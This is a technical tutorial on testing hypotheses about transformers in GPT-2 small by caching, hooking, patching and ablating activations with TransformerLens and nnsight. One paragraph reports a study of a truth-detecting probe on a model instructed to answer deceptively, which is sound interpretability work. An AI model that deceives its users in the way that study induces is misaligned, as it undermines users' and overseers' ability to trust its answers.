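# Caching, hooking and intervening on activations to test hypotheses about how transformers work

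## How a transformer computes, and what a mechanistic hypothesis claims

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a trained neural network's behaviour by the computation inside it. People design the training procedure, but that does not tell them what the network has learned (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Much of the field's evidence comes from one kind of experiment. A researcher runs the model on some text, records its activations (the numbers it computes between input and output), runs it again with some of those numbers replaced, and looks at how the output changes. Most of the models studied this way are transformers, the architecture behind ChatGPT and Claude, and the experiment works because of a few facts about how transformers compute.

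The running example is GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It is tiny by current standards and runs on an ordinary laptop.

### One prompt, from tokens to logits

A tokeniser first cuts a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000. The prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" becomes 14 tokens, one for each word and one for the comma. "John" is at positions 2 and 10, "Mary" is at position 4, and the final "to" is at position 14, where the model has to predict the next token.

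For each token, the model looks up a learned vector of 768 numbers (its embedding) and adds a second learned vector that encodes the token's position. The resulting 14 vectors are the starting state of the residual stream, the running vector at each position to which every later part of the model adds its output. The name comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which describes the stream as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and the layers pass information to each other only through it.

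GPT-2 small has 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11, and each consists of an attention layer followed by a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. An attention layer contains 12 attention heads working in parallel, and these heads are the only parts of the model that move information from one position to another. Each head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value, each 64 numbers long (12 heads of 64 make up the width of 768). To decide how much position *t* should take from an earlier position *s*, or from itself, the head compares the query at *t* with the key at *s*:

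$$A_{t,s} = \mathrm{softmax}_s\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{64}}\right), \qquad s \le t$$

The softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The full grid of weights is the head's attention pattern, and to say that a head "attends to" a token means only that the weight there is large. The head then averages the values using those weights and multiplies the result by an output matrix, which gives a 768-number vector to add to the stream at *t*:

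$$a_t = W_O \sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}\, v_s$$

Queries and keys determine where a head reads information from, while values and the output matrix determine what information it reads and how it writes that information out. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two functions are separable, and a hypothesis about a head usually makes a claim about each.

The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix that expands it to 3,072 numbers, applies a non-linear function to each number to get the neurons' activations, and multiplies these by a second matrix to get back to 768 numbers. That output also goes into the stream.

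Before each attention layer and each MLP, and once more at the end, the model normalises the vector it is about to use by subtracting the mean, dividing by the standard deviation, and applying a learned scale and shift. An "unembedding" matrix then turns the last vector at position 14 into one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

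### The residual stream as a sum

Since every head and every MLP adds its output to the stream, the final vector at a position is a plain sum. Write $x_t$ for the embedding at position *t*, $a_t^{l,h}$ for the output of head *h* in layer *l*, and $m_t^{l}$ for the output of that layer's MLP. Leaving aside some constant bias vectors, which are the same for every prompt:

$$x_t^{\text{final}} = x_t + \sum_{l=0}^{11}\left(\sum_{h=0}^{11} a_t^{l,h} + m_t^{l}\right)$$

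The sum at position 14 has 157 terms: the embedding, the outputs of 144 heads and the outputs of 12 MLPs. Textbook presentations of attention make this slightly harder to see because they concatenate the heads' results and multiply them by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that splitting the matrix into one block per head, multiplying each head's result by its own block and adding the products gives exactly the same answer.

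The unembedding is linear, so the logits split into per-component contributions in the same way, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains. However, the final normalisation divides the whole sum by a number that depends on every term in it, so the split is exact only if that number stays fixed at its value from the run in question.

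Because each component contributes a separate term to the sum, a researcher can replace one term with another vector without directly editing the others. Suppose the term belongs to a head in layer 9, at position 14. Everything computed before that head keeps its value, and so do the other 11 heads in the layer, which run in parallel with it. Together these make up 129 of the 157 terms. Besides the replaced term, that leaves 27 (three MLPs and the 24 heads of layers 10 and 11), which the model recomputes because they take the altered stream as input.

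Because of those 27 terms, nobody can calculate the result of an edit by subtracting one vector from the total. An undated note, *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, makes this point in response to looser claims in the field. The sum is exact for a run that has already happened, but adding a vector to the stream at one layer also changes every later contribution in non-linear ways, so the final vector does not simply shift by the amount added. The note also argues that the additive form guarantees nothing about how an edit will generalise. That seems right, but it matters little here because the researcher runs the edited model and measures the output.

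### The indirect object task

The obvious continuation of the example prompt is "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used sentences like it as a test bed and called the task indirect object identification (IOI). The first clause introduces two people. The second repeats the name of one of them (the subject, "John"), who gives something away, and the model should finish with the other name (the indirect object, "Mary"). The researchers generated the sentences from 15 templates, filled with random places, objects and single-token names. They used both orders of the names, so a model that always picked the first name would be right only about half the time.

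The usual score is the logit difference, here the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". Wang and colleagues measured a mean difference of 3.56 over 100,000 examples, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them. The ratio of two softmax probabilities is the exponential of the difference in their logits, so a difference of 3.56 makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

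That figure somewhat overstates how well the model does the task. The mean probability of the correct name was only 49%, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts GPT-2 small's accuracy at about 80%. The two scores presumably differ because accuracy requires "Mary" to beat every token in the vocabulary, including "the" and "her", while the logit difference compares only the two names. The logit difference is the better score for studying how the model tells the names apart.

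### What a mechanistic hypothesis asserts

These scores don't show how GPT-2 small does the task. It could list the names so far, drop any that occurs twice and output what is left, but quite different computations could produce the same answers. A mechanistic hypothesis is a claim about which computation the model uses. It has the form "this component, at this position, carries this information, and thereby causes this behaviour". Several such hypotheses, together with the connections between the components, describe a circuit.

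Suppose we hypothesize that a single head in a late layer copies the name "Mary" from position 4 into the residual stream at the final "to", and that this is why the model predicts "Mary". This hypothesis contains at least four claims, any of which could be false even if the others are true.

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| At "to", the head attends mainly to "Mary" | The weight is elsewhere, or stays on position 4 when the two names change places |
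| The vector it writes depends on the name it attends to | The vector is much the same for any name |
| That vector favours "Mary" over "John" in the logits | It raises both names equally, or neither |
| The model's answer depends on that vector | Replacing it leaves the logit difference where it was |

Wang and colleagues proposed something close to this for a few heads in GPT-2 small, and they tested the attending and the copying in separate experiments. Separate tests were justified because a head's attention pattern can be misleading about its function. In the same model, they also found induction heads, which were already known to attend to whatever followed the previous occurrence of the current token, helping the model continue repeated text. These heads showed their usual attention pattern in the IOI task, but later heads used their output instead as a signal of where the first "John"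 stood. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the signal is made.

### Why looking is not enough

The easiest evidence to collect is observational. A researcher can plot attention patterns or train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the text from an activation. Both methods can reveal information that doesn't affect the model's answer.

Barez and colleagues trace the dispute over attention patterns to 2019, when researchers argued over whether attention weights explain a model's output at all. Part of the problem is that the weight multiplies a value vector, as the equation for $a_t$ above shows. Ferrando and colleagues note that a large weight on a very small vector therefore contributes little. Even a large contribution to the residual stream may have no effect on later layers or the output.

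Probes can score well by memorising which words go with which label. To check for this, researchers give a probe a control task in which each word type gets a random label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes how this measures whether the probe has learned the concept or only the words. Even a probe that passes shows only that the information is present, and information stays in the residual stream unless a later component removes it. In GPT-2 small, for example, the vector at position 4 may well still encode "Mary" after the attention layer in layer 11, and a probe could read the name from it with high accuracy. But no attention layer remains to carry anything from position 4 to position 14, so whatever that vector holds by then cannot affect the prediction at "to".

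Experiments also find a gap between what a probe can decode and what affects the output in cases where the architecture does not guarantee one. A probe can overstate a component's role or understate it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision transformers that count objects in images. In the final layer, probes recovered the count well from the positions showing the objects, but replacing the activations there with ones from another image did not change the answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered little, but the same kind of swap flipped the prediction.

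Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe that detects truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google language model they had instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks an activation into many separate features, and ranked the features by how closely they align with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer is to them. The two rankings shared only about 12% of their top features. Removing the shared features flipped between 13% and 27% of the model's answers, depending on how many were removed, compared with 6% for features that ranked highly only for alignment with the probe and 1% for random features. On held-out data, the gap between shared and probe-only features was smaller, at 12% against 8.5%, so the probe-only features also have some effect. The three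 groups came in the same order in every check the researchers ran, which they could not have learned from the probe's weights alone.

### Setting a value instead of observing it

The underlying problem is ordinary confounding. In a normal run, the prompt determines both the head's output and the model's answer. Whenever the head's output encodes "Mary", the prompt has "Mary" as its indirect object, and every other component has had access to that information too. The head's output and the answer would therefore be correlated across thousands of prompts even if the head had no effect on the answer.

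Intervention breaks the link. The researcher keeps the prompt and forces the activation to some other value, so the prompt no longer determines it, while the rest of the model computes as usual. The notation comes from Judea Pearl's work on causal inference, where *do* marks a value that someone has set. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, write do(*S* ← 0) for forcing a set of components *S* to zero. If *D* is the logit difference and *a* an activation, the two quantities to keep apart are

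$$\mathbb{E}[\,D \mid a = v\,] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}[\,D \mid \mathrm{do}(a \leftarrow v)\,]$$

The left side is the average over prompts where the activation happened to be *v*, and the right side is the average when the researcher sets the activation to *v* regardless of the prompt. The claim that the model's answer depends on the head is about the right side.

Neural networks are unusually well suited to causal experiments. A researcher can run the same prompt through the same weights twice, changing one activation the second time, and attribute the whole difference in output to that change, whereas a doctor cannot give the same patient both the drug and the placebo at once. But the difference does not show what the activation represents. As the counting study also notes, an activation can matter because it carries the information in question or because it passes on some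 intermediate signal. Telling these apart requires probes, attention patterns or a look at the weights alongside the intervention.

### The loop

A test of a mechanistic hypothesis goes through five steps.

1. State a prediction. Name the component, the position, the change to make and the direction in which the output should move: for instance, that replacing this head's output at "to" will lower the logit difference. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe running the same intervention on every head in turn and plotting the effects. That is a good way to find a hypothesis, though the prompts that suggested it cannot then serve as an independent test of it.
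2. Cache. Run the unedited model and save its activations. In TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, which introduces an open-source library for this work, one call does it for GPT-2 small. The saved values for one layer on a 33-token sentence form an array of shape [1, 33, 12, 64]: one text, 33 positions, 12 heads, 64 numbers each.
3. Intervene. Run the model again with a hook, a function attached to a named point in the model, that replaces the chosen activation on its way through. The replacement may be zero, an average over many prompts, or the value saved from a different prompt.
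4. Measure. Compare the logit difference with and without the edit, over enough prompts that one odd sentence cannot decide the matter.
5. Check. Removing almost anything from a network does some damage, so a drop by itself proves little. Li and Subramani compare each set of components with a random set of the same size and the same mix of heads and MLPs, and they measure the damage on 200 examples kept apart from the 1,000 they used to find the components.

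## Hooks and the activation cache

In an ordinary run, the software returns the logits and discards the intermediate activations once later layers have used them. A hook therefore has to run during the computation to record or replace them.

### Forward hooks in PyTorch

Most open language models run on PyTorch, a Python library for neural networks. A PyTorch model is a tree of modules. GPT-2 small is one module containing 12 layer modules. Each layer module contains an attention module and an MLP module, and so on down to single matrices. Every module has a `forward` method that computes its output from its input.

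A forward hook is a function that PyTorch calls just after a module's `forward` has finished. PyTorch's *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook* gives the form it must take:

```python
hook(module, input, output) -> None or modified output
```

If the hook returns nothing, the model continues with the original output. If it returns a value, that value replaces the output and all later modules compute from it. Registering a hook returns a handle, and calling `handle.remove()` detaches the hook. The function on that page attaches a hook to every module, and PyTorch's developers intend it only for debugging. Experiments normally use `register_forward_hook`, which attaches a hook to a single module.

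These hooks attach to modules, but some of the most interesting activations in a transformer are not the output of any module. The attention pattern is usually a temporary variable inside the attention module's `forward`. By the time a hook on that module runs, `forward` has already multiplied the values by the pattern, and the output matrix has summed the results of all 12 heads.

A hook can also fail to run. PyTorch runs hooks only when code calls the module itself, and calling the module's `forward` method directly skips them without warning, according to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.hook_points*. In a forum thread, *Pytorch Transformer doesn't work with register_forward_pre_hook*, a user put hooks on the linear layers of a small transformer and found that the one inside PyTorch's own attention module never ran. The attention code probably reads that layer's weights directly without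 calling the layer.

### HookPoints

TransformerLens, the library that the previous section mentioned, solves the first problem by adding modules that do nothing. TransformerLens' *The Hook System* defines a `HookPoint` as an identity module (one that returns its input unchanged) at a named position in the model. Inside an attention layer, the code looks roughly like this:

```python
pattern = self.hook_pattern(softmax(scores))
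z = self.hook_z(pattern @ v)
```

When no hooks are attached, these lines give the same result as they would without the hook points. But the pattern is now the output of a module, so a researcher can attach a hook to it. Neel Nanda, who wrote the library after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team, credits the idea to Garcon, an internal Anthropic tool.

The function a researcher attaches is simpler than a raw PyTorch hook:

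```python
def hook_fn(tensor, hook):
    ...
```

Here `tensor` is the activation and `hook` is the `HookPoint`, whose `hook.name` identifies where in the model the function is running. The library passes the second argument by keyword, so the parameter has to be called `hook`. A function can replace the activation by returning a tensor of the same shape. A function that returns nothing leaves the activation unchanged unless it edits the tensor in place, for example with `tensor[:, 4] = 0`. In-place edits take effect because the model still uses the same block of memory.

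Several hooks can share a hook point. They run in the order the researcher registered them, except that a hook registered with `prepend=True` moves to the front. The order matters when one hook saves an activation and another replaces it. If the saving hook runs second, it records the replacement.

### Hooks that outlive their run

A hook belongs to the model object, so it stays attached after the run unless something removes it. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.HookedRootModule module* calls this the main trap of hooking in PyTorch and gives a typical case in which someone attaches a faulty hook, then attaches a corrected version without removing the first, so both run.

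A hook left attached by mistake is hard to spot because the model keeps producing plausible text. If a hook that zeroes one head is still attached when the researcher next measures the "unedited" logit difference, that baseline comes from an edited model, and zeroing the same head again will appear to have no effect. If a loop zeroes each of the 144 heads in turn but never removes its hooks, the tenth measurement is taken with ten heads zeroed.

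The library's main functions avoid this by attaching hooks for one run and removing them afterwards. A `with model.hooks(...)` block does the same for several runs. A hook added by hand with `add_hook` stays until the user calls `model.reset_hooks()`, and TransformerLens includes a warning that an error inside a hook can end a run before the automatic clean-up. Calling `reset_hooks()` before every baseline takes almost no time and removes leftover hooks in both cases.

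Some hooks should persist, such as one that logs an activation throughout training. A hook with `is_permanent=True` survives an ordinary reset, and removing it requires `remove_all_hook_fns(including_permanent=True)`.

### run_with_cache

`run_with_cache` attaches a hook to every hook point to save the activation there, runs the model once, and then removes the hooks. It returns the logits and the activation cache, which is a dictionary of the saved activations keyed by hook name.

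```python
import torch
from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge

torch.set_grad_enabled(False)
model = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2")
model.enable_compatibility_mode()   # keeps the older hook names

prompt = "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to"
logits, cache = model.run_with_cache(prompt)

cache["blocks.9.hook_resid_pre"].shape     # [1, 15, 768]
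cache["blocks.9.attn.hook_pattern"].shape  # [1, 12, 15, 15]
```

The second line of shapes reads as one prompt, 12 heads, 15 positions attending and 15 positions attended to.

The fifteenth token is a beginning-of-sequence token, which TransformerLens puts in front of the 14-token prompt by default, even for models trained without one. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module*, the reason is that attention heads tend to use the first position as a resting place when they have nothing to attend to. Counting from zero, as Python does, the extra token is at index 0, "Mary" is at index 4 and the final "to" is at index 14, which happen to be the position numbers from the previous section. With `prepend_bos=False`, every prompt token moves down by one and index 4 is "went". According to the same page, off-by-one position errors usually come from this setting.

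### Choosing a hook name

Each hook name corresponds to a different question about the model. The shapes below are for layer 9 of GPT-2 small on the 15-token input.

| What the researcher wants to know about | Hook name | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the model has written at a position before layer 9 | `blocks.9.hook_resid_pre` | [1, 15, 768] |
| The same, after layer 9 | `blocks.9.hook_resid_post` | [1, 15, 768] |
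| What one head has gathered, before its output matrix | `blocks.9.attn.hook_z` | [1, 15, 12, 64] |
| Where a head attends | `blocks.9.attn.hook_pattern` | [1, 12, 15, 15] |
| What the MLP adds to the stream | `blocks.9.hook_mlp_out` | [1, 15, 768] |
| Individual MLP neurons | `blocks.9.mlp.hook_post` | [1, 15, 3072] |

Replacing the residual stream at a position replaces the combined output of every earlier component there, so it can show that some information passes through that point but not which component put it there. For a claim about one head, `hook_z` is the natural choice because it stores the weighted average of the values separately for each head. Each head has its own block of the output matrix, so setting a head's 64 numbers also determines the 768 numbers it adds to the stream.

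TransformerLens can also save those 768 numbers for each head, under `hook_result`, but only after a call to `set_use_attn_result(True)`. They take 12 times as much memory as `hook_z`, and a researcher can compute them from `hook_z` and the weights.

Editing the attention pattern is a more specific test because it changes where the head reads from but leaves the values as the current prompt produced them. The pattern holds the weights after the softmax, so setting one weight to zero leaves the rest adding up to less than one. To block attention to a token and have the other weights grow to compensate, a researcher can instead set that token's score to a very large negative number in `hook_attn_scores`, which holds the scores before the softmax.

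The choice between `hook_v` and `hook_z` is similar. Changing a head's value vector (`hook_v`) at "Mary" alters what every later position can read from "Mary" through that head, while changing `hook_z` at the final "to" alters only what the head writes at "to", regardless of which positions it read from.

### What a full cache costs

Most activations take up space in proportion to the length of the text, but attention patterns grow with its square, because every position has a weight for every position. For a text of 1,024 tokens, the longest GPT-2 small accepts, with each number stored in 32 bits (4 bytes), the patterns alone take

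$$12 \text{ layers} \times 12 \text{ heads} \times 1{,}024^2 \times 4 \text{ bytes} = 603{,}979{,}776 \text{ bytes} \approx 604 \text{ MB}.$$

The scores before the softmax have the same shape and their own hook point, so a full cache holds another 604 MB of those. The residual stream entering all 12 layers takes 38 MB altogether. The other activations that TransformerLens lists for this model add up to roughly 0.7 GB, for a total of about 1.9 GB for a single text, compared with about 0.5 GB for the weights of GPT-2 small.

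For the 15-token prompt, the patterns take 130 kilobytes and nobody needs to think about any of this. With long texts, large batches or bigger models, it pays to save less. The `names_filter` argument accepts a hook name, a list of names, or a function that returns true for the names to keep:

```python
_, cache = model.run_with_cache(
    prompt,
    names_filter=lambda name: name.endswith("hook_resid_post"),
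)
```

Adding `stop_at_layer` ends the run early, which also saves time when only the first layers are needed. The `device` argument moves saved tensors from the graphics card to ordinary memory, but this slows the run considerably, according to the TransformerLens documentation.

Another option is to compute the required statistic inside a reading hook and discard the activation. TransformerLens' notebook does this to find induction heads. It feeds the model ten sequences of 50 random tokens, each sequence repeated once, and attaches a hook to every layer's attention pattern. The hook stores each head's average attention to the token an induction head would attend to. This produces a table of 144 numbers, one per head, instead of 58 MB of patterns, and head 5 in layer 5 stands out.

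### run_with_hooks

To change an activation, the researcher passes `run_with_hooks` a list of pairs, each consisting of a hook name and a function. The code below continues from the cached run above and zeroes one head's contribution at the final "to":

```python
mary = model.to_single_token(" Mary")
john = model.to_single_token(" John")

def logit_diff(logits):
    return (logits[0, -1, mary] - logits[0, -1, john]).item()

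def zero_head(z, hook):
    z = z.clone()
    z[:, -1, 9, :] = 0          # every prompt, last position, head 9
    return z

edited = model.run_with_hooks(
    prompt,
    fwd_hooks=[("blocks.9.attn.hook_z", zero_head)],
)
print(logit_diff(logits), logit_diff(edited))
```

The leading spaces in `" Mary"` and `" John"` matter because the tokeniser has different tokens for a word with and without a leading space. `to_single_token` raises an error if the string is not exactly one token, which catches names that the tokeniser would split.

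In the notebook's example, a hook zeroes the value vectors of one head in layer 0 while the model processes the 33-token sentence from the previous section. The model's loss, its average error in predicting each next token, rises from 4.00 to 5.45. The head is head 7 in the accompanying text but head 8 in the code. A reader couldn't tell from the output which is right, since a hook edits whichever head the code specifies.

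Replacing an activation with something other than zero takes only a small change to the code. To patch in an activation from another prompt, for example, the hook function returns the value from that prompt's cache.

### What changed in TransformerLens 3.0

Most published code for these experiments uses `HookedTransformer`, a class from versions 1 and 2 of the library. It reimplemented every supported model in one common architecture, so a script written for one model worked on all of them. However, somebody had to translate each new architecture by hand, and any difference from the original was a possible bug.

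*TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) announced a different design in April 2026. Its new `TransformerBridge` class loads the original model from Hugging Face, the company that distributes most open models, and wraps hook points around the model's existing modules. Each architecture needs only an adapter that maps its parts to TransformerLens's standard ones. Larson, the project's main maintainer, said it covered 48 architectures and about 9,000 models, compared with roughly two dozen model families when version 2 came out.

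Hook names change with the new class. The residual stream entering the first layer was `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` and is now `blocks.0.hook_in`, and the stream leaving it is `blocks.0.hook_out`. TransformerLens's migration guide says the old names work automatically, but the library's page on hooks says to call `enable_compatibility_mode()` first, which is safe either way.

TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists `attn.hook_out` as the new name for two different tensors, the attention layer's output and the residual stream after attention. A reader can check which one it is by adding cached activations. In GPT-2, the stream entering a layer plus the outputs of attention and the MLP equals the stream leaving it, so if `hook_in`, `attn.hook_out` and `mlp.hook_out` add up to `hook_out`, then `attn.hook_out` is the attention output alone. According to the same page, the input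 to the output matrix, `attn.o.hook_in`, commonly has its heads side by side in one row of 768 numbers. Code that expects a separate axis for heads, as `zero_head` does, will raise an error on a tensor of that shape.

### Weight processing

The change most likely to alter a user's numerical results is in how the weights are loaded. `HookedTransformer` rewrote a model's weights in four ways on loading, to make the model easier to analyse without changing its next-token probabilities. `TransformerBridge` leaves the weights as they are unless the user calls `enable_compatibility_mode()`.

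Folding the normalisation merges its learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ into the matrix multiplication that always follows. If $\hat{x}$ is the normalised vector before the scale and shift, and the next layer has weights $W$ and bias $b$, then

$$W(\gamma \odot \hat{x} + \beta) + b = \big(W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\big)\,\hat{x} + (W\beta + b).$$

The library stores the bracketed terms on the right as the new weights and bias, so the scale and shift are no longer separate steps. Dividing by the standard deviation is not linear, so that step remains.

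Centring the writing weights removes the mean from everything a component adds to the residual stream. This doesn't change the model's predictions, because every layer subtracts the mean before it reads the stream. Centring the unembedding subtracts the same number from every logit, so the differences between logits stay the same. A softmax depends only on those differences, so the log probabilities don't change either, as TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer* explains.

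The last rewrite moves the constant bias $b_V$ out of each value vector. A head's attention weights add up to one, so if $u_s$ is the value vector without its bias,

$$\sum_s A_{t,s}(u_s + b_V) = \sum_s A_{t,s}\,u_s + b_V,$$

and the model can add the constant (after multiplying it by the output matrix) in the layer's output bias instead.

An unedited run gives the same predictions with either set of weights, but an edited run may not. Suppose an older script zeroes a head's `hook_z`. With processed weights, the head's constant $b_V$ has been folded into the output bias, so the edit doesn't remove it. With raw weights, $b_V$ is part of `hook_z`, so the edit removes it too. Moving the script to the new class without compatibility mode may therefore change the measured effect of the head. It is also unsafe to patch activations saved under one set of weights into a run that uses the other.

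Processing also matters for any analysis that multiplies a component's output by the unembedding to see which tokens it favours. Without folding, that calculation leaves out the final scale and shift, and the library's reference page warns that the results will be misleading. Once TransformerLens' notebook has folded the shift into the unembedding, it appears as a fixed amount added to each token's logit, about 1.3 more for " John" than for " Mary". That gap is the same whatever the prompt, and it is over a third of the average logit difference of 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured on the IOI task. The raw model has the same bias, though it is harder to see, which is one reason to test prompts in which each name takes each role.

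Moving older code to the new class means changing the import and the loading line and adding a call to `enable_compatibility_mode()`. `run_with_cache` and `run_with_hooks` work as before. Scripts can no longer use `start_at_layer` to resume from a saved residual stream partway through the model. The bridge raises an error if they try, because Hugging Face's code now controls the loop over layers. `HookedTransformer` still runs in version 3, but TransformerLens' *Model Tables* marks it as deprecated and says the next major version will remove it.

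### Plain PyTorch and nnsight

None of this requires TransformerLens. In Hugging Face's version of GPT-2, the matrix that turns `hook_z` into the attention output is a module named `transformer.h[9].attn.c_proj`. PyTorch also has pre-hooks, which run just before a module and can change its input. A pre-hook on `c_proj` that zeroes columns 576 to 639 at the last position does nearly the same thing as `zero_head` (on raw weights). Pre-hooks work on any PyTorch model and add no dependency, but the researcher has to know the module's name in that architecture, work out which columns belong to head 9, and remove the handle afterwards.

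The library nnsight sits between the two. NDIF, the National Deep Inference Fabric, began it at Northeastern University, and NDIF's *nnsight* page on the Python package index lists version 0.8.4. It works on any PyTorch model and keeps the model's own module names, but lets the researcher write the edit as ordinary code inside a block:

```python
from nnsight import LanguageModel

model = LanguageModel("openai-community/gpt2")
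with model.trace(prompt):
    model.transformer.h[9].attn.c_proj.input[:, -1, 576:640] = 0
    logits = model.lm_head.output.save()
```

When Python reaches the second line of the block, the model hasn't run yet. The library collects the instructions and carries them out during the run, and `save()` keeps a value that the library would otherwise discard. NDIF shows the same intervention in both styles and describes its own as more concise. NDIF is judging its own product, but the snippet above needs no hook function or clean-up.

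Because the instructions are delayed, the model can also be on another machine. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues call this deferred remote execution in *NNsight and NDIF* (2025). NDIF keeps large open-weight models loaded on its servers, where many researchers can use the same copy. With `remote=True`, nnsight sends the instructions there and returns whatever the researcher saved. This suits models too large for a laboratory's own hardware, but it does not give access to the internals of a model whose developer has not released the weights. For GPT-2 small, the choice between nnsight and TransformerLens is mostly a matter of taste, though TransformerLens's standard hook names are a good reason to prefer it.

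### Checking the plumbing

A mistake in a hook seldom raises an error and more often produces a number that looks like a finding, so it makes sense to test hooks on cases where the right answer is known in advance. The four checks below take a few seconds on GPT-2 small. The code uses the TransformerLens model from earlier and two prompts that differ only in who gives the drink.

```python
a = "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to"
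b = "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to"
logits_a, cache_a = model.run_with_cache(a)
logits_b, cache_b = model.run_with_cache(b)

name = "blocks.6.hook_resid_pre"
fired = []

def identity(x, hook):
    fired.append((hook.name, x.shape))
    return x

def patch_from(source):
    return lambda x, hook: source[name].clone()

def run(fn):
    return model.run_with_hooks(a, fwd_hooks=[(name, fn)])

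def same(x, y):
    return torch.allclose(x, y, atol=1e-3)

out = run(identity)
assert fired                                      # 1
assert same(out, logits_a)                        # 2
assert same(run(patch_from(cache_a)), logits_a)   # 3
assert same(run(patch_from(cache_b)), logits_b)   # 4
```

The first check is whether the hook fired. If it never runs, the output doesn't change, and the researcher may conclude that the component has no effect. A filter function that matches no hook name can cause this without raising an error. It also helps to check the shape of the recorded activations and the number of recorded entries, since a hook can fire more than once per run. When TransformerLens' notebook prints every hook as it fires, the normalisation hooks before attention appear three times in a single run, apparently once each for queries, keys and values. A hook there that added to a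 running total would count everything three times.

The second check runs a hook that returns its input, which should leave the logits unchanged. If they change, an old hook is probably still attached or was attached when the baseline ran.

In the third check, the hook replaces the activation with the saved value from the same prompt, which again should change nothing. A difference suggests that something has altered the cache since the run that produced it, or that the two runs used different settings. The check can't detect a wrong position or head, because writing a value back where it came from has no effect, and it can't detect a hook that never fires.

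The fourth check covers the opposite case, where the output should change completely. It replaces the residual stream at every position on entry to layer 6 with the stream from prompt *b*. The patch must cover all positions because layers 6 to 11 also read from earlier positions. Later layers receive information only through the stream, so the logits should match those of *b*. TransformerLens' notebook has a similar pair of prompts, with logit differences of 4.276 and −2.738. Patching the whole stream from the first into the second should give 4.276 at any layer. A result of 3.9 would mean a bug, even though it could look like a partial effect.

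The code allows a tolerance because small rounding differences are normal, particularly on graphics cards or in 16-bit arithmetic. TransformerLens' `transformer_lens.benchmarks.hook_registration` module defaults to a tolerance of 0.02 when comparing the bridge's activations with those of a reference model. Two runs of the same model on the same machine should agree much more closely than two different implementations.

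### Faults that pass the checks

In-place edits can silently corrupt a cache, because a saved activation may share memory with the one the model is using. For example, the residual stream leaving layer 8 is the same tensor as the one entering layer 9. If a researcher caches a run while another hook edits `blocks.9.hook_resid_pre` in place, the saved `blocks.8.hook_resid_post` can change too, and the cache will then show an edit in a layer that nobody touched. Similarly, if a patching function returns a tensor straight from the cache, a second hook could modify the cache itself. The calls to `clone()` in the code above prevent both problems by copying the tensor first.

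Misaligned tokens are a more common problem. All of these experiments assume that index 4 plays the same role in every prompt. If one name takes two tokens, every later token shifts by one position, and a patch at index 10 may put the activation of a comma where a name should be. The fourth check won't catch this if the two prompts have the same total length, because it replaces every position. Printing both prompts with `to_str_tokens` and comparing them line by line will reveal the misalignment. The IOI prompts avoid the problem by using single-token names.

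Batches add padding, the filler tokens that bring shorter prompts up to the length of the longest. If the padding is on the right, `logits[:, -1]` is the prediction after the filler for every prompt but the longest. Padding on the left makes the last position correct, but "Mary" then has a different index in each prompt. The simplest solution is to group prompts by length so that they need no padding. When generating text, the bridge's `generate` function ignores the setting for the beginning-of-sequence token and uses the tokeniser's default, so the text may come from a slightly different input than the one the researcher cached.

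Attention patterns can also be missing altogether. Many current models use fused attention, which computes the result from queries, keys and values in a single optimised routine and never stores the full pattern. This saves a lot of memory, as the 604 MB figure shows, but it means hooks can't read or change the pattern. Hugging Face models often load this way by default, and setting `attn_implementation="eager"` when loading selects the slower version that computes the pattern explicitly. In nnterp, an add-on that gives nnsight standard module names, access to attention weights is off by default, as NDIF's *nnterp.standardized_transformer module* shows. For some architectures, TransformerLens recomputes attention step by step so that the hooks for scores and pattern fire. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components package* describes a wrapper that does this for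 one family of models. The bridge is again running its own version of attention for those models, so it is sensible to also compare its logits with the original model's.

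## Ablation: removing a component's contribution

Ablating a component means replacing its activation with a value that carries no information about the current prompt. If the model then does worse, the component was contributing something. Kadem and Zheng's *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) traces the use of this method on attention heads to Michel and colleagues. In 2019, they set the output of one head at a time to zero in BERT, a language model with 144 heads, and found that most heads made little difference to accuracy.

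Zero is the obvious replacement, but there are others, and the choice can decide which components look important.

### Four replacement values

$a(x)$ is the component's activation on prompt $x$, and $M(x; a)$ is the model's output on $x$ with that activation set to $a$. $D$ is the set of prompts under study. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) compares the main options for ablation in similar notation.

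| Ablation | Replacement for $a(x)$ | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | How does the model do if the component adds nothing? |
| Mean | $\bar{a} = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}[a(x')]$ | How does it do if the component gives its average output on every prompt? |
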